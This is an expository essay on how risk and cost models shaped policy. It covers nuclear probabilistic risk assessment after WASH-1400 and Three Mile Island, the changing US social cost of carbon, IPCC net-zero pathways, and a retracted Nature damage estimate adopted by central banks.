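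An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree runs the other way. It starts from the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and that either of two pumps can then supply emergency water. Each pump fails to start once in 100 tries. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 tries:

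1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

The yearly chance of a broken pipe with no emergency water is then

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million.

Now suppose a technician has left the valves shut on both pumps' lines once in 1,000 times. Either this or the failure of both pumps cuts off the water, so the two chances add up to 0.0011. The yearly risk becomes about 1.1 in a million, 11 times as high. A shared cause like this can dominate the result, and it is easy to overlook because each component looks reliable on its own. People face the same problem when they multiply probabilities to estimate the risk from AI.

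### The Rasmussen report and the meteorites

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead the first full study of this kind. His team examined two reactors in detail. A separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over the work by the time the final report, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and concluded that most meltdowns would kill few people or none.

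Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared 100 reactors with other hazards. It concluded that the reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people in a single event, a chance of one in a million per year. The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. The worst case in the full report included about 3,300 early deaths, and some 45,000 deaths from cancer over the following decades. The summary's charts also gave little idea of how uncertain the figures were.

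RAINS users chose among its scenarios and could correct the data and have the model run again. WASH-1400 was handled in nearly the opposite way. It was begun by an agency that wanted nuclear power to grow, it gave the public finished conclusions, and its most quoted number was a total that nobody could check.

Critics in Congress and among physicists pressed for a review, and the NRC appointed a group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group published its findings in September 1978. It could not tell whether the report's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the report had greatly understated the margins of error. It called the summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". But it thought fault trees and event trees were sound methods that the NRC should use more. They had shown that small leaks, routine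 disturbances and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, on which the safety rules concentrated.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Many people took this as a rejection of the whole study, including the part the Lewis group had praised.

On 28 March a minor disturbance stopped the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours while the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation got out. Somebody had also left the valves on the backup feedwater lines shut, which made the first minutes more confusing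 but probably did not change the outcome.

This was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that WASH-1400 had ranked above the big pipe break. But the accident fit poorly with the report's overall estimate of the chance of a meltdown, 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about a 2.5 percent chance of a meltdown in that time. One accident cannot prove the estimate wrong, but it gave no reason to trust it.

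### How the method became routine

The accident led the NRC back to the method it had seemed to abandon two months before. The agency began using risk studies to find weak points that its older rules had missed. One was the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, which it addressed with a rule in 1988. That year it also asked every operator to examine its plant for severe-accident weaknesses, and nearly all responded with a probabilistic study. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using such studies throughout its work where the methods and data were good enough.

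Under the NRC's 1998 guidance, operators can use risk models to support a request to change their licence. An operator that wants to test a pump less often, for example, calculates how much the change would raise the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC generally treats an increase of less than one in a million as very small. Even then, the operator has to show that the plant keeps its safety margins and its independent layers of protection, in case the model has left something out.

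## The social cost of carbon: a model's number inside regulations

The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies have put this figure directly into the calculations they use to justify regulations, whereas negotiators used the models of acid rain and ozone mostly to make comparisons. Since 2008 the agencies' figures have ranged from about $1 to $190 a tonne, and since 2025 the White House has told them not to use one. Climate science explains only part of these changes. Much of the rest came from decisions about whose harm to count and how much to discount future harm.

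### From one tonne to a dollar figure

The number comes from an integrated assessment model (IAM), which joins the economy, emissions, the climate and climate damage in one calculation. The best known is DICE, which the late William Nordhaus first presented in 1990. The calculation has five steps:

1. Project population, income and emissions, often for two or three centuries.
2. Work out how much carbon dioxide stays in the air and how much the world warms.
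3. Convert the warming in each year into lost income, using an equation called the damage function.
4. Add some extra carbon dioxide in one year and run everything again. A single tonne is too small to register, so modellers add many and divide afterwards.
5. Subtract the damage in the original run from the damage in the new one, year by year, discount each difference to its present value, and add them up.

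If Δ*D*ₜ is the extra damage per tonne after *t* years and *r* is the discount rate, the social cost of carbon is

Σₜ Δ*D*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

The damage function is the weakest link. In DICE, the share of world output that remains after a warming of *T* degrees is

1 / (1 + *aT*²)

In the 2008 version *a* was about 0.0028, so three degrees of warming cost 2.5 percent of output and six degrees cost 9 percent. Nordhaus fitted the curve to estimates for separate sectors, such as farming and coastal property, at a few degrees of warming. Nobody has data on a modern economy in a world six degrees warmer, so the estimated loss at that temperature depends on the decision to square *T*. In 2012 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman added a term with a much higher power. His version also fits what economists know, and at three degrees it gives nearly the same loss as DICE, about 3 percent, but at six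 degrees it gives a loss of half of world output.

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called the damage functions "completely ad hoc" and the models "close to useless" for policy. He also doubted estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. An average of published studies gave about a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 7°C, and he thought even that implied more knowledge than scientists had. Modellers often respond to such doubts by running the models thousands of times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain parameters. Pindyck (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, said this "would buy us nothing", because the probability distributions those values are drawn from are also guesses.

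His alternative was to ask experts how likely an extreme loss is, such as a fifth of world output, and how large a cut in emissions would prevent it. Dividing the present value of the loss by the tonnes of emissions cut gives an average cost per tonne. His survey, published in 2019, produced a figure of $200 or more, which fell to between $80 and $100 when he dropped outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers. The method is easier to follow than an IAM, but it relies on experts' guesses instead of guesses built into equations.

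Weitzman's best-known objection concerned rare disasters. If an outcome ten times as bad is always one-fifth as likely, each step up in severity adds twice as much to the expected harm as the step before, and the total grows without limit. In 2009 he showed that something similar can happen in climate economics when the chance of extreme warming shrinks slowly enough. Nordhaus replied that this result requires a society willing to pay any amount to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, and that no such society exists. Weitzman agreed that a calculation needs some upper limit on the loss, but the choice of limit can then matter more than everything economists have measured.

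### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

Suppose that a tonne emitted today does $1,000 of damage in 100 years. Its present value is $1,000 divided by (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰:

| Discount rate | Present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | $138 |
| 3% | $52 |
| 7% | About $1 |

No dispute about the climate itself is likely to move the answer by a factor of 120, as the step from 2 to 7 percent does here. Economists usually build the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

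*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is the rate at which people value wellbeing less just because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If our descendants are much richer than we are, an extra dollar will matter less to them than it does to us.

In 2006 Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, called for immediate and drastic cuts in emissions. He set *η* at 1 and *δ* close to zero, because he considered it unethical to give people less weight for being born later. Nordhaus used a *δ* of 1.5 percent and an *η* of 2, in an attempt to match what investors earn in markets. With growth of 2 percent a year, Stern's choices give a discount rate of about 2 percent and Nordhaus's give 5.5 percent. At those rates, the $1,000 is worth $138 to Stern and about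 $5 to Nordhaus.

The case for market rates is that money not spent on cutting emissions can go into other investments, which may leave future people better off. Stern's side can reply that investors in those markets are deciding about their own lifetimes, and that nobody has promised to give the proceeds to the people harmed by warming. Pindyck thought economists had little to contribute to the ethical question and that policymakers should choose *δ*. He put Stern's social cost of carbon above $200 a tonne and Nordhaus's at around $20 or less. Stern and Nordhaus also differed over damage, warming and the cost of cutting emissions, but Pindyck pointed out that either would have reached roughly the other's answer with the other's inputs.

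### How a court put the number into American rules

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set new fuel-economy standards for light trucks. For the 2011 models, it tightened the standard to the point where going further would have cost manufacturers more than the added benefits were worth. It counted fuel savings and the noise and crashes caused by extra driving, but left out the benefit of lower carbon dioxide emissions because it thought published estimates of that benefit varied too much to use.

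In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily by assigning no value to cutting carbon emissions, since that value was "certainly not zero". The agency argued that assigning no value was different from assigning a value of zero, but the judges wrote that they failed to see the difference. Under the agency's method, leaving out a benefit directly weakened the standard. A National Academy of Sciences committee had used $50 per ton of carbon, which equals $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide and would have added about 15 cents to the value of each gallon saved.

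Agencies at first chose their own figures. *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (Hahn and Ritz, 2015) reports that the EPA once used $40 and $68, while several Department of Energy rules used a range of $0 to $20. In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to agree on one set of values. The group ran DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND, with the same economic and emissions scenarios, and averaged the results. In 2010 it published a central figure of $21 a tonne, at a discount rate of 3 percent. It also published a higher value, from the worst 5 percent of outcomes, to represent the risk of catastrophe. In 2013 the central figure rose to $33, with the same discount rates, only because the developers of the three models had released new versions.

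President Trump disbanded the group in 2017 and told agencies to follow White House guidance from 2003, which focused on harm within the United States and set default discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The EPA kept the same models and otherwise changed little. Its 2019 rule on power plants used figures of $8 at 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In 2021 the Biden administration brought back the earlier global estimates, adjusted for inflation, with a central value of $51. Counting only American harm had therefore cut the figure to roughly a sixth, and using the 7 percent discount rate cut it to an eighth of that.

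| Year | Dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | None | Highway agency considered it too uncertain |
| 2010 | 21 | Three models, global harm, 3% |
| 2013 | 33 | New versions of the same models |
| 2019 | 1 to 8 | American harm only, 7% and 3% |
| 2021 | 51 | Earlier global estimates restored, 3% |
| 2023 | 190 | New models, global harm, 2% |
| 2025 | None | White House considered it too uncertain |

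*Dollars are those of the time or a few years earlier. The 2019 figures come from one power plant rule.*

There are good arguments both for counting only harm to Americans and for counting harm worldwide. Most American regulation weighs costs and benefits to Americans, and it is not obvious that climate rules should differ. But if every country ignored the harm it does abroad, all would emit too much, and a country that counts foreign harm may persuade others to do the same. The models also estimate domestic harm poorly, because they leave out much of the damage that would reach Americans through trade, migration and conflict.

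### Which rules did the number change?

There is less evidence than the fame of the social cost of carbon suggests that it changed the content of federal rules. Hahn and Ritz examined 53 cost-benefit analyses of major federal rules between 2008 and 2013. In 50 of them the benefits exceeded the costs, and in nearly all of those they did so even without counting carbon. In the other three the costs exceeded the benefits even with carbon included, and the EPA seems to have gone ahead because the law required limits on the pollutants concerned. More than half the rules were efficiency standards for products such as dishwashers and electric motors, which generally pay for themselves in lower energy bills.

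The social cost of carbon did change the economic ranking of the options within a few rules. Hahn and Ritz could not tell whether the agencies then chose differently, because agencies consider more than net benefits.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, maintains that including the social cost of carbon often turns a rule's net cost into a net benefit. Hahn and Ritz found otherwise, but they studied rules only up to April 2013, a month before the central figure rose from $21. A figure of $190 could matter more. The largest climate rule of 2024, for cars and light trucks, was expected to prevent 7.2 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055 and bring net benefits of $2 trillion. At $230 a tonne, the EPA's value for 2030, the avoided emissions would be worth about $1.7 trillion. On this rough arithmetic, they accounted for most of the net benefit, but the rule's other benefits would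 still have exceeded its costs.

The clearest cases in which the social cost of carbon changed the content of a policy come from the states. In August 2016 New York's utility regulator decided to pay struggling nuclear plants for the carbon dioxide they kept out of the air. It took the federal social cost of carbon, $42.87 per short ton, subtracted $10.41 for the carbon price that power plants in the region already paid, and multiplied the rest by the emissions that a megawatt-hour of nuclear power avoided. The result was $17.48 per megawatt-hour, or nearly $500 million a year. The regulator's staff had earlier proposed basing the payment on the plants' running costs, so the social cost of carbon replaced that method and set the price. It probably did not decide whether the plants would get help, because the state already wanted to keep them open. Illinois wrote a similar value, $16.50 per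 megawatt-hour, into its law on nuclear subsidies that year.

The first Trump administration also used a lower number to help undo rules. In September 2018 the Bureau of Land Management repealed most of a 2016 rule against wasting methane from oil and gas wells on public land. It valued the methane with a similar calculation that counted only harm within the United States, which made the rule's costs appear to exceed its benefits. In 2020 a federal judge threw out the repeal, partly because of that calculation. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the lower estimates "played a role" in several such rollbacks. The administration had already promised most of them, so the number probably had more effect on how agencies defended the rollbacks than on whether they pursued them.

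### The $190 estimate and its critics

The National Academies recommended in 2017 that the government replace the three old models with separate parts that specialists could update one at a time. The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) largely followed that advice. It combined new projections of population, income and emissions with a widely used climate model, and averaged the results of three damage functions. Two of them, DSCIM and GIVE, add up damage from studies of particular sectors. The third summarises earlier published estimates. This partly answered Pindyck, because the sector studies use data on how heat has affected deaths, harvests and energy use.

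The results agree fairly well. For a tonne emitted in 2030, GIVE's estimate is $219 and the average of all three is $230. But all three use the same projections, climate model and discounting, so their agreement is little evidence that those parts are right.

The EPA used a discount rate that starts at about 2 percent, based on market interest rates, and tends to fall over time because future rates are uncertain. If the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth either $370 or $1 today, which averages to about $185. That corresponds to a single rate of 1.7 percent, well below the 4 percent average of the two rates.

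The new science and the lower starting discount rate each raised the figure by more than half. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the restored estimates of 2021 gave $89 at a rate of 2.5 percent. The new method gave $140 at a starting rate of 2.5 percent and $230 at a starting rate of 2 percent.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, reran GIVE with other assumptions. Frei, Dayaratna and Gae (2025), in *Calculating the "Social Cost of Carbon" with the GIVE Model*, obtained these averages for a tonne emitted in 2030:

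| Change to GIVE | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|
| None (starting rate of 2%) | 219 |
| Starting rate of 1.5% | 350 |
| Starting rate of 2.5% | 145 |
| Ignore all damage after 150 years | 127 |
| Lower climate sensitivity, from Lewis | 195 |
| Much lower climate sensitivity, from Christy and McNider | 80 |

They concluded that officials could get whatever answer they wanted and that Congress should ban the use of the number. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, but some of the changes are large. Ignoring damage after 150 years gives no weight to people born later, and Christy and McNider's estimate of warming is far below what most climate scientists expect. Even so, the lowest figure in the table is higher than the $51 agencies had been using.

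The group also accused the Biden administration of choosing assumptions to raise the social cost of carbon. The group's own model runs partly contradict this. With a constant discount rate of 2 percent, GIVE's average estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $697, several times the EPA's figure. The EPA's figure was lower because its formula ties the discount rate to economic growth, which more heavily discounts damage in very rich futures, where there is most to lose.

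Those runs also illustrate Weitzman's point. With Lewis's lower climate sensitivity, the median fell by more than 29 percent in some cases, while the average fell by only about a tenth. The standard deviation was $4,782, although 95 percent of the results were below $353. One run of about $480,000 a tonne among 10,000 would be enough to produce a standard deviation that large, and would add $48 to the average.

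The EPA's main reply to critics is that its figure is probably too low. The figure leaves out most damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, as well as the risk of abrupt shifts in the climate, and anything left out counts as zero. Later research gives this reply some support. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a study of workers' lost productivity, which many models ignore. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026), find that projections which ignore differences between seasons understate the harm to growth. But other omissions may make the figure too high, because people will adapt to a hotter world in ways that past data cannot show. The field has also had failures, including a prominent damage estimate that *Nature* retracted.

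Outside reviewers praised the 2023 method. In the EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper called it a "huge advance". *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, endorsed it as the best available science. Neither reviewer was detached, since Cropper had co-chaired the National Academies committee whose advice the EPA was following, and Resources for the Future had led the development of GIVE. They make a strong case that the new method improves on the old one, but they do less to answer Pindyck, who doubted that a government could learn much about a catastrophe from any such model.

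### Back to no value

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. In May the head of the White House's regulatory office sent agencies a memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), that went further than anything in the first term. He told them to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires, and not to put a dollar value on the harm even where a court makes them quantify emissions. He expected the exceptions to be "few to none". His reasons included uncertainty about discount rates, economic growth and future technology, and also about whether human emissions are changing the climate, which scientists do not seriously doubt.

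This is close to the argument the highway agency lost in 2008. Clark wrote that no Supreme Court decision requires agencies to put a value on emissions. If appeals courts disagreed, agencies were to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow such rulings in other cases. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the 2009 working group, said that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy, as Friedman reported in *The New York Times*.

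The EPA followed the memo within weeks. In June 2025 it proposed to repeal limits on carbon from power plants, and its analysis put no value on the extra climate damage. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, described this as the end of the metric under Trump.

In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 "endangerment finding", the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and with it every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. Trump advertised savings of $1.3 trillion. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, found almost $1.5 trillion of costs in the EPA's main analysis, mostly for fuel and repairs. A scenario with cheaper oil showed a net gain of $250 billion, and the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) gives $920 billion for the most favourable scenario.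 None of the EPA's scenarios included climate damage, although the agency expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055.

Putting the old values back shows how much depended on leaving them out:

| Value per tonne | Climate damage from 8.3 billion tonnes | Effect on the EPA's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| $8 (2019) | $66 billion | The net gains remain |
| $51 (2021) | $420 billion | The gain with cheaper oil becomes a loss |
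| $190 (2023) | $1.6 trillion | Every scenario shows a loss |

These figures are rough because the emissions would be spread over almost 30 years, but the value per tonne rises over that time, which offsets much of the discounting.

A higher social cost of carbon might have embarrassed the EPA without stopping the repeal. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles in order to address global climate change, and that argument does not depend on costs and benefits. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) report in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* that environmental groups have sued and that a final decision could take years. If the repeal survives, a later president could restore the $190 figure in a day but would have no vehicle standards to apply it to.

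Some states still refer to the social cost of carbon. Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reported in October that the Virginia governor's new energy plan mentions it.

### Would climate policy do better without it?

Some supporters of climate policy welcome the end of the social cost of carbon. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, by an economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimates, accepts much of the criticism from Heritage and Pindyck that a model that can justify almost any value is a fragile basis for policy, and that false precision may weaken trust in the sounder science behind it. But the essay rejects the conclusion that the government should do nothing. Governments try to prevent nuclear war even though nobody can put a price on that either.

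Britain has used an alternative since 2009, when it stopped valuing emissions by the damage they do and began valuing them by the cost of meeting its legally binding targets. This still requires a model, but estimating the cost of cutting emissions over a few decades is easier than estimating damage over three centuries. The acid rain negotiators did much the same when they agreed on how far to close the gap and used the RAINS model to find the cheapest way to do it. Kaufman (2026), in *What economists just don't get about climate change*, adds that carbon dioxide accumulates, so the aim is to bring emissions down towards zero. Pricing one tonne at a time can favour cheap cuts now over costlier changes that would make that possible.

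The United States, however, has no binding national emissions target from which to derive such a price. Its agencies still have to compare costs and benefits in dollars, and leaving out the carbon estimate has the same effect on the total as counting the harm as zero. A government that has already decided how far to cut its emissions can reasonably drop the number, but for one that hasn't, even a poor estimate with a wide range is probably better than none.

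## Climate scenarios and a retracted damage estimate

A government that prefers an emissions target to the social cost of carbon still needs a model, usually to set the date. Many countries have promised to reach net zero by about 2050, meaning that they will then remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. The date comes largely from models that calculated the cheapest way to limit warming, which in most of them included removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide late in the century. A reader cannot tell this from the date alone. In 2024 central banks around the world adopted a damage estimate that depended just as heavily on a model's assumption, and the researchers who produced it retracted it a year later.

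### Why the cheapest pathway cleans up later

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. A temperature limit leaves open how quickly to cut emissions. As *Evaluating multiple emission pathways for fixed cumulative carbon dioxide emissions* explains, warming closely follows the total carbon dioxide emitted, whatever the pathway. Modellers therefore gave their integrated assessment models a fixed total, the carbon budget, and had them find the cheapest way to meet it by 2100. In simplified form, the problem is to

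minimise Σₜ *C*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ, subject to Σₜ (*E*ₜ − *R*ₜ) ≤ *B*

Here *C*ₜ is the cost in year *t* of cutting emissions and removing carbon dioxide, *r* is the discount rate, *E*ₜ is emissions, *R*ₜ is removal and *B* is the budget. In such a model, the world can exceed the budget for decades as long as removal brings the total back down by 2100.

Discounting makes it attractive to delay emissions cuts and remove carbon dioxide later. Suppose avoiding a tonne today costs $20 and removing one in 70 years costs $200. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the later removal has a present value of less than $7, so waiting is cheaper in the model. At 2 percent the present value is $50, so cutting emissions now is cheaper. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues tested this effect in 2019 with a carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes. Lowering the rate from 5 to 2 percent reduced net removal over the century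 by about 300 billion tonnes.

Most of the removal in these models came from growing plants, burning them in power stations, then capturing and burying the carbon dioxide, a method known as BECCS. Hardly anyone was doing this, but the modellers assumed it would work on a large scale at a certain price.

Starting late also requires deeper cuts later. *Implication of Paris Agreement in the context of long-term climate mitigation goals* describes one set of pathways in which the world could still emit the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100 if it began cutting early, but had to get down to 2 billion if it put off serious cuts until 2020.

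### How "net zero around 2050" became law

The Paris conference asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, for a report on 1.5°C of warming, which came out in October 2018. In the pathways that stayed below 1.5°C or exceeded it only slightly, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero "around 2050". That date summarised many model runs, half of which reached net zero between 2045 and 2055. In the pathways for 2°C, emissions reached net zero around 2070.

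All the 1.5°C pathways with little or no overshoot used some removal, between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes over the century, when the world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. The IPCC illustrated the choice with four pathways, the last of which overshoots 1.5°C by a wide margin before returning to it:

| Pathway | Energy use in 2050 compared with 2010 | Removal by BECCS up to 2100 (billion tonnes) | Land for energy crops in 2050 (million km²) |
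|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | −32% | 0 | 0.2 |
| P2 | +2% | 151 | 0.9 |
| P3 | +21% | 414 | 2.8 |
| P4 | +44% | 1,191 | 7.2 |

P4 would need an area of land almost the size of Australia. P1 avoids BECCS, but only by assuming that the world uses a third less energy while its economy grows. The IPCC's summary also warned that removing several hundred billion tonnes of CO2 might not be feasible or sustainable. All of this was in the summary, but lawmakers can write a date into law much more easily than the conditions attached to it.

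Britain is a well-documented example. A week after the report appeared, the government asked its official climate advisers whether to change its target. Working from the IPCC's pathways, they recommended net zero by 2050, and in June 2019 Parliament adopted that target in place of an 80 percent cut. The pathways probably explain the move from 80 percent to net zero better than they explain the choice of year. The year 2050 was already in the British law of 2008, and Sweden had legislated for net zero by 2045 before the report came out.

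A net-zero date is also a poor guide to total emissions, which depend on the path taken to reach it, as *Uncertainties around net‐zero climate targets have major impact on greenhouse gas emissions* points out. If annual emissions fall in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes in 2020 to zero in 2050, they total 600 billion tonnes. If they stay at 40 billion until 2040 and then fall in a straight line to zero in 2050, they total 1,000 billion.

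Other models give later dates. In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, the 2023 version of DICE keeps warming below 2°C by avoiding 55 percent of emissions in 2050 and 99 percent only in 2100. These cuts are smaller than those in most other studies, partly because the model assumes that every country takes part and none wastes money.

The climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters attacked the reliance on removal in *Science* in 2016, calling it "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If the technology fails, people born later will have to live with the extra warming. A 2024 review, *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, found that the world removes about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, including BECCS, account for 1.3 million tonnes of that. In P4, BECCS alone removes an average of 17 billion tonnes a year over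 70 years, about 13,000 times as much as all the newer methods combined in the review.

Modellers reply, fairly, that their pathways are scenarios, not recommendations, but some have accepted part of the criticism. In 2019 Joeri Rogelj and other leading modellers wrote in *Nature* that setting targets for 2100 may encourage pathways that delay action and rely on carbon dioxide removal to make up for it. They proposed limiting the peak temperature instead, and deciding separately how much carbon dioxide to remove after that. Some removal would still be necessary, since some emissions from farming and aircraft are very hard to eliminate. But somebody would have to choose the amount openly, whereas previously the discount rate had strongly influenced it.

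### A 19 percent loss of income

In April 2024 *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change*, a new estimate of what warming will cost. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, used about 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions to measure how changes in the weather affect economic growth.

Their method was a regression, which finds the coefficients that best fit past data. Leaving out several terms, it looks like this:

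*g*ᵢₜ = *β*₀Δ*T*ᵢₜ + *β*₁Δ*T*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + … + *β*₁₀Δ*T*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁₀ + other weather + fixed effects + error

Here *g*ᵢₜ is the growth of income per person in region *i* in year *t*, and Δ*T* is the change in average temperature from the year before. The other weather terms cover total rainfall, the number of wet days, extreme rain and day-to-day swings in temperature. The fixed effects account for lasting differences between regions, so that the estimated effect of heat does not include other lasting reasons a hot region is poor.

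The terms for earlier years, called lags, matter most. If one degree of warming lowers growth by half a percentage point a year, income ends up about 0.5 percent lower when the effect lasts one year and about 5 percent lower when it lasts ten. Kotz and colleagues found that the effects of temperature lasted 8 to 10 years. They considered this a cautious choice because some earlier studies had assumed that the effects on growth never end.

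The team fed climate projections into the fitted equation and estimated an average income loss of 19 percent, or $38 trillion a year, by 2049, with a likely range of 11 to 29 percent. The loss is relative to a world without further climate change, so most people would still be richer than today. The results for high and low emissions were statistically indistinguishable until 2049, so the team called the loss "committed".

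PIK's press release, *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* (2024), stressed that the damage was six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. This comparison is a weak argument for cutting emissions, because cuts cannot prevent damage the world is already committed to. The paper said that it was only comparing magnitudes, and that the benefits of cutting emissions would come after 2049.

### From *Nature* to the central banks

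The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of some 150 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios. Its members and commercial banks use them in stress tests, which are estimates of a bank's losses under bad conditions. In November 2024, seven months after the paper came out, the NGFS adopted the paper's damage function for Phase V, the fifth edition of the scenarios.

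The new function roughly tripled the projected loss of world output in 2050, from between 2 and 5 percent to between 7 and 15 percent, depending on climate policy, according to NGFS (2024). The previous function had considered only average temperature, but the network attributed most of the increase to the new function's use of lags to capture lasting effects on growth. It also warned about the wide range of uncertainty. The bank ABN AMRO reported in *New NGFS scenarios* that damages were now two to four times as large.

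There is little evidence that the new figures changed what regulators required of banks. The regulators' stress tests listed in Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* all used earlier editions of the scenarios. An exercise by the European Central Bank and other authorities concentrated on the risks of moving away from fossil fuels, which depend much less on estimates of weather damage. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office cited the paper, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Turns out major climate study peddled by media relied on bunk data* (2025), and a senator read it into the Congressional Record, according to The Daily Wire's *Democrats love citing this one climate change study*, but neither act was a policy decision.

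### Uzbekistan

Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, checked the result by removing one country at a time from the data. Most removals hardly mattered, the Daily Herald reported, but removing Uzbekistan cut the estimated loss by 2050 from 19 to 6 percent, and the estimated loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent.

In the data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by nearly 90 percent in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90 percent in 2010. World Bank figures cited by the news agency Fergana put the country's growth between −0.2 and 7.7 percent a year. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the drop in 2000 to late-1990s figures converted at the wrong exchange rate. A small country could affect the result so much because a regression minimises the sum of squared errors.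 An error of 90 percentage points counts 900 times as much as one of 3, so the coefficients shift to fit it.

Christof Schötz (2025), who also works at PIK, raised a different objection in *Matters Arising*, arguing that the 1,600 regions provide much less information than 1,600 independent observations would. If 20 regions of a country boom and slump together, they are closer to one observation than to 20. The original analysis treated regions as independent, but the part of growth that the regression could not explain had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. When Schötz allowed for this, the effect of average temperature was no longer statistically significant, and the high- and low-emission results remained indistinguishable beyond 2100. This means that these data could not establish how much harm warming does, not that warming is harmless.

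The authors agreed with most of the criticism and posted a revision in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek figures, dropped growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a control for long-term trends, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The estimated loss fell only to 17 percent, but the likely range widened to between 6 and 31 percent.

Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this did not solve the problem, because regions that share an economy move together even when they are far apart. His own figures show that, in the original model, regions of one country more than 1,000 kilometres apart were as closely correlated as nearby ones. The 17 percent is also less reassuring than it looks, because the authors changed their statistical controls when they corrected the data.

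*Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They planned to submit a new version for peer review.

### What the banks did next

The network kept Phase V in use. In August 2025 it had told users about the criticism and said the revision had "limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to bear the retraction in mind and repeated that its scenarios "are not forecasts". It also listed the outputs the paper affected. Outputs for climate policy alone were mostly sound, as were the separate short-term scenarios. The network promised a new method by the end of 2026 and a scientific advisory committee.

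A scenario's starting assumptions can be hypothetical, but a damage function is a claim about how economies behave, and the evidence for this one had been withdrawn. Calling the scenarios "not forecasts" therefore does not answer the criticism. Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of how climate research enters policy, argued in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025) that users should ignore the Phase V results altogether. His advice is sensible for the physical damage estimates but goes too far for the outputs that never used the paper.

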